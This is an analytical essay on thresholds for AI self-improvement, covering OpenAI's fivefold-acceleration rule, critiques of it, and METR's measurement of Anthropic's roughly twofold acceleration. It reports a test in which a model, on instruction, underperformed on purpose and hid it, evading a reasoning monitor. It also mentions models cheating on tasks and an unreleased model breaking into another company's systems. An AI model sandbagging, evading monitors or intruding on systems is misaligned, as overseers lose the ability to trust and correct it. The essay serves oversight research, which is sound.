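Davidson and Thomas Houlden revised the 1.4 figure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get easy gains from new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by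 2030. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

Most of these steps are informed guesses, and changing one can change the answer. The doubling, for instance, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which point to a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which point to 2.5. Using 1.7 would make the final estimate about 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

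Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as one quantity, because that implies enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Some number of first-year students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, improvement therefore feeds itself only if returns exceed 1 on both capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task, and efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work.

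Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and at 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. The biggest uncertainty is how fast AI is becoming more efficient, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

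The same uncertainty could reverse the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Their requirement of a 15% productivity gain per index point assumes that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. They also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth. With that figure, the requirement drops to about 7%, which is below the 9% that they estimated for recent models. (They think even 9% is probably too high, since it relies on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.)

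Better data could move the estimates in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made a runaway loop look less likely than it should have, but they also ignored improvements that help mainly at larger scales of computing, which made it look more likely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to test how far research labour can substitute for computing power. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

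### Measuring the ratio

Burtsev's own variables are even less certain. No one has directly estimated the potential feedback, the closure or the hardening, and the six-month delay is only a plausible value. The model also assumes that a single number describes research capability, and the scenarios assume that current methods have a fixed limit.

A company could try to estimate the ratio by experiment. To measure the feedback, it could give a new model to some randomly chosen teams and the previous model to others, then count the improvements each group contributes to the next system. To measure the hardening, it could check how much less a team achieves now than it did a year ago with the same AI and chips.

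Suppose the new model is 10% better, the teams using it achieve 12% more, and the hardening over the same step cuts results by 10%. The ratio is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. But if each measurement could be wrong by five percentage points, the true ratio could be anything from about 0.5 (7 divided by 15) to 3.4 (17 divided by 5).

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also conclude that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress. Only the companies can run these experiments on their own research, and outsiders lack even basic figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues still do not know how large that share is.

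With so much uncertainty, the effect of a limit at 1 would depend on who had the burden of proof. If companies had to show that they were below 1, as the Beijing statement implies, hardly any could, even among those with no runaway loop. A regulator that had to show a company was above 1 could seldom act before the acceleration was obvious. Forethought warns that it might then be too late to put the necessary safeguards in place.

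## OpenAI's threshold of fivefold acceleration

OpenAI's limit on self-improvement is mainly a limit on speed, so nobody has to estimate whether AI progress is causing further progress. It comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities the company considers most dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as the ability to accelerate AI research.

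Each category has two levels. A model is "High" in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The specific requirement at this level is tighter security, including strict limits on who can get at the model. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

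- **The leading indicator** is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **The lagging indicator** is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model has to cause this speed-up and sustain it "for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

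OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it has not written that standard yet.

These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the High and Critical ratings in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models in July, rated them below High for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was also below High in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

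OpenAI includes the category because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. At Critical, new risks might appear faster than the company's current oversight could identify them. OpenAI intends High as an early milestone, by which it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it would need later. The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High threshold as low enough, because models below it "aren't scary in this category". OpenAI does not explain why it chose a factor of five for Critical.

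### Thirty months of progress in six

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule would apply too late. If research jumps to five times its 2024 pace and "several months" means six, the company will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the lagging indicator is met. The post rounds this up to three years. At four weeks per generation, the company will have taken six steps as large as the one from o1 to o3 and will be halfway through a seventh.

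This calculation is generous to OpenAI because it leaves out the time it takes to reach the fivefold pace. If research sped up steadily over a year, from the 2024 pace to five times that, the year would add 36 months of progress, bringing the total to five and a half years. The lagging indicator might also never be met. Research at four times the 2024 pace would produce eight years of progress in two years without meeting it.

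The leading indicator, a model better than the best human researchers, could stop development earlier, since either indicator is enough. The LessWrong post gives it little weight, arguing that such a model would be too late a warning. Research could also speed up fivefold without one. By Amdahl's law, AI that did 80% of the work instantly would make research five times faster, even if no agent could replace a scientist. OpenAI treats full automation and fivefold acceleration as signs of the same thing, but a company could have either without the other.

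OpenAI has a good reason to wait for several months of evidence before a halt. Progress might jump for a few weeks because a large shipment of chips arrived or two projects finished together, and stopping the company for that would be expensive and pointless. But this doesn't explain why nothing happens between High and Critical. OpenAI could keep its demanding test for a halt and still commit to a milder step at a lower speed, such as an outside review. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the pace.

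### How long is a generation?

The lagging indicator is imprecise, despite containing a number, because OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor a way to tell when two improvements are equivalent, as the LessWrong post points out. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and the one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks later. If the change from 5.6 to 6 marks a new generation, OpenAI was working at two and a half times the 2024 pace. Otherwise, the interval is not evidence of its pace. Release dates are also a poor measure of how fast a company is working, because it can develop several models at once and choose when to publish them.

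The word "causing" adds another difficulty, because extra staff and chips would also speed up research. The company would have to estimate how fast research would have progressed without its models, which requires some of the same evidence as the critical ratio.

The post also questions whether anyone could detect a fivefold acceleration. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods double the efficiency of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, every 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range is wide, but a fivefold acceleration would fall outside it, with a doubling every 0.9 to 2.9 months. A twofold acceleration would mean a doubling every 2.3 to 7.2 months, which overlaps with the original range. A high threshold would thus be reached later and be easier to measure. The post's stronger argument is that recent gains have come largely from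 later stages of training, where measurements are worse. A few months of data would also give a much less certain estimate than a long trend.

"Superhuman research-scientist agent" has no test at all. For the High level, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five sets of tests:

- finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for its chips
- speeding up the training of a small language model
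- improving an existing model through further training
- competing in data-science contests

The first set is the most realistic, with 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI cautions that success on training tasks with a small model does not show that an AI could design and run training at the largest scale. None of the five measures how long it takes to produce a new generation of models, as the lagging indicator does.

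Even the High threshold is open to interpretation. Five days after the system card placed GPT-6 Astra below High, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That sounds like more than one assistant per researcher. OpenAI could reply that a day of an agent's work is worth much less than a day of a good engineer's, but the framework includes no method for comparing the two.

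A rule based on test scores also depends on the model performing as well as it can, and a capable model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, and none on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if the model tried it. The model was following instructions, and there is no sign here that it hid its research ability.

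### OpenAI decides when its own rule applies

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible".

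According to the LessWrong post, self-improvement was the only one of the three categories in which no outside organisation tested GPT-5.5. Specialist groups and government institutes tested the model's biological and cyber abilities. Similarly, the GPT-6 Astra card describes tests by SecureBio for biology and by the security company Irregular for hacking, but names no outside tester in the self-improvement section.

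In June 2026, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, with access to the model's raw reasoning. According to a secondhand summary by Tabbit, METR did not consider the results evidence that Sol had reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. This is better than no outside check, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

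A dispute over OpenAI's self-improvement threshold might resemble the one over its cybersecurity threshold. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) discussed whether OpenAI had crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. One suggested that the threshold might require a more serious break-in, such as taking control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

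The Critical level for cybersecurity carries the same promise to halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level. It paused some of its work and strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September, less than four weeks later, it released the model, having judged those safeguards sufficient. The promise had real effects, but OpenAI decided both when the model might have reached the level and when work could continue.

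OpenAI would face a stronger conflict of interest over self-improvement. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, sets three main goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of the loop. If that researcher turned out to be superhuman, the company would have to announce that it had achieved this goal and immediately stop development.

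### A two-month time horizon as the trigger

As a replacement, the LessWrong post proposes that developers halt when a model's time horizon on METR's tests, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. The reason given for two months is that a good researcher might need about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The post describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary.

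In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities that matter for AI R&D were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. On its new, harder tasks, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Since time horizons count working time, two months should mean two working months, or about 347 hours. Reaching that would take 3.7 more doublings, or about 13 months, which would put the halt around the end of 2027. If two months meant calendar time, or about 1,460 hours, the halt would come after about 21 months, in the summer of 2028. The ambiguity in "months" therefore moves the date by eight months, though a drafter could easily fix it.

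The proposed trigger would probably apply earlier than OpenAI's in a rapid acceleration. If the time horizon suddenly began to double five times as fast, about every three weeks, it would pass 347 hours in less than three months. OpenAI's lagging indicator would be met after six months, when the time horizon would have grown from 27 hours to about 8,700, or more than four years of a person's working time.

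But the time horizon is less certain than these calculations suggest, because it can depend on how METR scores cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. At the November growth rate, the first result would have put the halt almost 18 months away, and the second less than six weeks away. A company with a large investment at stake would argue for counting cheating as failure, and it might be right, but somebody would have to settle the scoring rules before the result was known.

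METR's warning about measurement applies to this trigger. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks are less and less useful for measuring further progress. Longer tasks would take a long time to prepare. If a test had 20 tasks of two working months each, and three different people did each one to establish how long it took, the work would take about ten years of working time in total. Even if all 60 people worked at once, the models' time horizon would grow by almost half in the two months they took. Testers could estimate the human times instead, but developers could then dispute the estimates.

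Tasks are also easier to measure when a computer can check the answers, and much of research can't be checked that way. A model might complete a two-month programming project and still be bad at deciding which experiment to run. A limit based on the time horizon would then require a halt before AI could do the work of the researcher in the example. METR's figure of 27 hours also covers only public models. A company could have crossed the line unnoticed months earlier with a model it used only internally, unless the independent body could test that model as well.

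Still, the proposal improves on OpenAI's rule in two ways. Outsiders could see that the trigger was getting close, and the company would not be the one to decide whether it had been reached. Like OpenAI's framework, the proposal doesn't say what would allow development to resume.

### If a rival goes ahead without safeguards

The framework also has a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, on three conditions:

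1. OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, its safeguards can prevent less harm. The third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The LessWrong post calls the clause an escape hatch.

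The third condition is weak because it depends on how good the rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% and still satisfy the condition. Most of the restraint would have to come from the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one. The clause doesn't mention the promise to halt, but OpenAI could resume sooner if it lowered the standard its safeguards had to meet.

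The argument for the clause is also weaker for self-improvement than for the other categories. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company that refuse them may prevent little. But a runaway loop at one company doesn't make a loop at another harmless. Each company could lose control of its own models, so a second unsafe loop would add to the danger. If OpenAI applied its first condition strictly, it could therefore seldom use the clause here. It would more likely be tempted to use it out of fear that the rival was pulling ahead, which is not one of the conditions. (OpenAI has since called for limits that the leading companies would share.)

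OpenAI would also find it hard to confirm what a rival has done. Anyone can test whether a public model will help with a weapon, but a company that used AI to speed up its own research would do so privately. OpenAI would need evidence from inside the company to show that the clause applied.

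## Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress and the attempts to measure it

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, well below OpenAI's factor of five. It let an outside evaluator spend eleven weeks inside the company looking for signs of acceleration. The evaluator's main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but it was uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

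The rule belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Progress counts as dramatically accelerated by AI if it meets two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
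2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition concerns the *acceleration factor*, which is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in a stated earlier period. This differs from *uplift*, which is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. Uplift can be large while the acceleration factor stays small, because researchers who write code ten times faster may still have to wait for chips.

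The words "expects" and "plausibly" make this rule easier to trigger than OpenAI's lagging indicator, which measures only past progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold based on effective compute. The company would have crossed it if effective compute had grown as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024, or roughly 1,000-fold instead of 35-fold. The new baseline is the fastest sustained rate rather than an average, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

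METR calls Anthropic's threshold an "early warning threshold". Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier promise to pause alone, so crossing the threshold does not commit it to stop unilaterally, whereas reaching the Critical level would commit OpenAI to do so. This makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that it has crossed the threshold. It also means that a correct measurement, if anyone could make one, would not slow development unless Anthropic or someone else decided to act on it.

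### From a staff survey to "not yet by a factor of 2"

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

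METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence did not adequately show it. The survey was one of the main problems. It had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A unanimous "no" is less reassuring when the sample is small. If none of 20 employees thinks a model could do a colleague's job, as many as 14% of all employees could still think so. The survey's coarse options also make it a poor warning system, because a model could go from doing a third of the job to doing most of it without changing anybody's answer from "no" to "yes".

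METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation, which the July rule does cover. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This kind of evidence becomes available only after people have started using the model.

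Anthropic's next report came out in August, under the new threshold. In public, the company stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A saturated test is one on which models already score so highly that further improvement hardly shows. (This is one attraction of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.)

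The private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR learned from it. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

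At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes two years' worth of progress in a year and six days. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so "less than 2" was technically defensible but not very informative. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more useful to readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then.

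### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

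The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. It estimated an acceleration factor of 1.9, meaning that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased Anthropic models raised this figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. The internal models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. METR dated each internal model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which no outsider would know.

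METR also reanalysed the benchmarks using different assumptions about how hard the tasks are and how their difficulty is distributed, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

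| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| AECI, before METR's assessment added recent internal models | about 1.7 |
| AECI, with those models | 1.9 |
| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, across different ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

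Most of the METR team settled on "about 2" for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer, after weighing the benchmarks with other evidence. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. Anthropic's rule is about "overall" capabilities, which should include that work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress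 from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

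Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is good, at least for anybody who wants AI research to go more slowly, because an accurate public account of what speeds up a laboratory would also be a guide to doing it. A regulator or inspector could see the evidence under a duty of secrecy, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it. For now, METR controls its own methods and conclusions, but others can check them only with what Anthropic lets them use.

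METR disclosed other weaknesses in the arrangement. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it future access if it criticised redactions. These weaknesses don't show that the estimate is wrong, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back is less independent than an enforcer that can take measurements without a company's permission.

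### Why an estimate of 1.9 does not settle it

The best estimate, 1.9, is just below a line at 2, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody could therefore prove that Anthropic had crossed the line, nor could Anthropic prove that it had not. Treating the interval as a rough spread of likely values centred on 1.9 gives around a 40% chance that the true factor exceeds 2.

Even that is too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which is why different analyses give values as low as 1.1. More testing of the same models would not resolve a disagreement about those assumptions.

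Waiting for more data would help, but slowly. The error in a measured trend shrinks roughly in proportion to the trend's length raised to the power of 1.5. If Anthropic kept producing models at the same rate, the true factor were exactly 1.9 and the earlier pace were known perfectly, METR would need nearly four years of data instead of one to bring the top of the interval down from 2.8 to below 2. In that time Anthropic would have made progress that would have taken more than seven years at the old pace.

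The difficulty is that the estimate is so close to the threshold. OpenAI's factor of five would be easier to distinguish from normal variation in research progress, but the warning would come later.

The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic's rule refers to the *fastest sustained* rate before AI contributed much, while METR calculated its figure of 1.9 by comparing the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above that average for part of the period, the figure measured against that pace would be about 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the acceleration might look larger than it is.

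It is hard to find an earlier period for comparison that is free of AI's influence. Anthropic's engineers were already pasting in code from chatbots in 2023, and AI agents were writing code well before October 2025. To the extent that these tools helped, the old pace was already a little accelerated, and the true factor is higher than 1.9. An older baseline would avoid this problem but could attribute too much of the later speed-up to AI labour. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers made that change of method, so a baseline from before reasoning models would count some of their contribution as AI's.

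Anthropic could make its rule definite by naming the index, the baseline dates and the part of the interval that counts. A cautious version would treat the line as crossed once the upper end of the interval passed 2, unless the company could show otherwise. By METR's figures, Anthropic would already have crossed that line by a wide margin. A version that required the lower end to pass 2 would give the company the benefit of the doubt, perhaps for years. The policy's threshold of 2 leaves open which version applies, and that choice matters more than whether the threshold is 1.8 or 2.2.

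### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Another test of the estimate is what it implies about Anthropic's staff. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of 2.

AI progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better software, meaning the methods that get more out of each chip. Suppose each supplies half, so that a pace of 1 consists of 0.5 from computation and 0.5 from software. If computation keeps growing as before, it still contributes 0.5. Doubling the pace to 2 then requires 1.5 from software, so software has to improve three times as fast as before.

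Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two about equal weight. The pace of software improvement is then proportional to the product of the square roots of labour and of the chips available for experiments. If the chips stay the same, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

The same steps give very different answers for the other estimates:

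| Acceleration factor | Software must improve | Labour must increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2-fold |
| 1.5 | 2 times as fast | 4-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times as fast | 7.8-fold |
| 2 | 3 times as fast | 9-fold |
| 2.8 | 4.6 times as fast | 21-fold |

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a range of 4 to 21 for labour. Choosing different models is enough to lower the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which cuts the implied labour by more than half.

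Cotra allows for uncertainty about the weights. If software supplied two thirds of progress, for example, it would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast for the total to double, and labour would have to rise about sixfold. Cotra also allows that AI may not have caused the whole acceleration, and estimates that labour would have to rise by a factor of four to nine at the start.

To keep up the faster pace, the uplift from AI has to keep growing, because a laboratory that moves twice as fast also uses up easy discoveries twice as fast. Suppose that each year of progress at the old pace made the next year's discoveries require 20% more labour, and that hiring supplied the extra 20%. At double speed, the labour required would grow by 44% in a year, but hiring would still add only 20%. AI would have to make up the difference, so a ninefold uplift would have to rise to nearly elevenfold by the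 end of the year. Cotra guesses that the uplift now needed is about tenfold, though it could be much lower or higher.

Cotra asks readers to picture a tenfold speedup as every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Probably no amount of hiring could have achieved this. A team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person, because its members have to coordinate and wait for each other.

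Anthropic's staff report a speedup close to the calculated figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement may also be a coincidence, since the calculation could have produced almost anything from 4 to 21.

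Self-reports have a poor record. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools, and their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but may have needed only two of the charts. METR found reasons to doubt even the smaller figures.

The amount of code gives a less subjective estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa applied several economic models to this figure, and all of them implied an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. An uplift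 of just over two would also be well below nine.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such figures more strictly. An uplift of 4 would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have reached that level. Yet by Cotra's method, even an acceleration of 1.5 requires an uplift of 4. Anyone who accepts METR's main estimate therefore has to either believe in an uplift that seemed implausible a few months earlier or explain the acceleration some other way.

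Some forecasters seem to have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But the square in the calculation comes from assuming that Anthropic's researchers had no more chips for their experiments than they would have had anyway, which may be wrong.

### Credit for the chips

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation as the cause, but companies also use chips to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have several times as many ideas has a strong reason to give them several times as many chips, because ideas are worth very little if nobody can test them.

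This fits what some employees told METR. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written news site's summary of Tadepalli's post, describes another as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". A third thought that hiring, rather than AI or chips, was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

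Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research computing a weight of 0.45. Because the weights add up to 1, software improves three times as fast if AI triples the labour and the company triples its research chips. By Cotra's first step, that is enough to double overall progress. Tripling both inputs therefore has the same effect as a ninefold increase in labour alone, which makes the required uplift look less extraordinary.

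The formula also suggests how to divide the credit. When labour and chips grow by the same factor, 55% of the gain goes to labour and 45% to chips, matching their weights in the formula. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, which gives 44% to AI and 36% to research computing, so neither gets more than half. The other 20% stays with whatever other factors METR had in mind.

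The calculation describes what a sensible company would do and contains no figures for what Anthropic did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for Epoch AI, shows that the company certainly had more chips to allocate. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. However, this spending includes the chips that serve customers. And if spending has grown fourfold every year, that growth alone does not explain why progress sped up in late 2025. For compute to explain it, either research's share of the spending or the growth rate would have to have risen.

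Tadepalli also assumes that each extra chip costs about as much as the last. The price might rise steeply instead, for example if the company has to take chips away from paying customers. Anthropic would then add fewer chips, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But to bring AI's share up to METR's 80%, the cost of an extra unit of computing would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling, according to Barlark. Slowness in moving chips into research could also bring the share up to 80%, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since these companies argue every month about how to divide up their chips.

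Any such split is weak because the effects of labour and chips multiply, so AI's share depends on which is counted first. If both triple, the extra labour alone would make software improve 1.83 times as fast as before, and the extra chips alone 1.64 times as fast, but together they would make it improve 3 times as fast. Counting AI first credits it with 0.83 of the total gain of 2, or about 41%. Counting the chips first credits AI with 1.36, or 68%. And if the company bought the chips only because AI had produced so many ideas to test, AI could arguably be credited with the whole gain.

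Anthropic's second condition does not specify which of these ways of counting to use. The doubling must be plausibly due to AI "rather than" to faster growth in computing power, but a laboratory could have both. If AI led to the faster growth in computing power, the condition is probably met. If AI by itself must account for the whole doubling, the condition is much harder to meet. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI's part alone amounted to a doubling. With a share of 44%, it would have to reach about 3.3 times.

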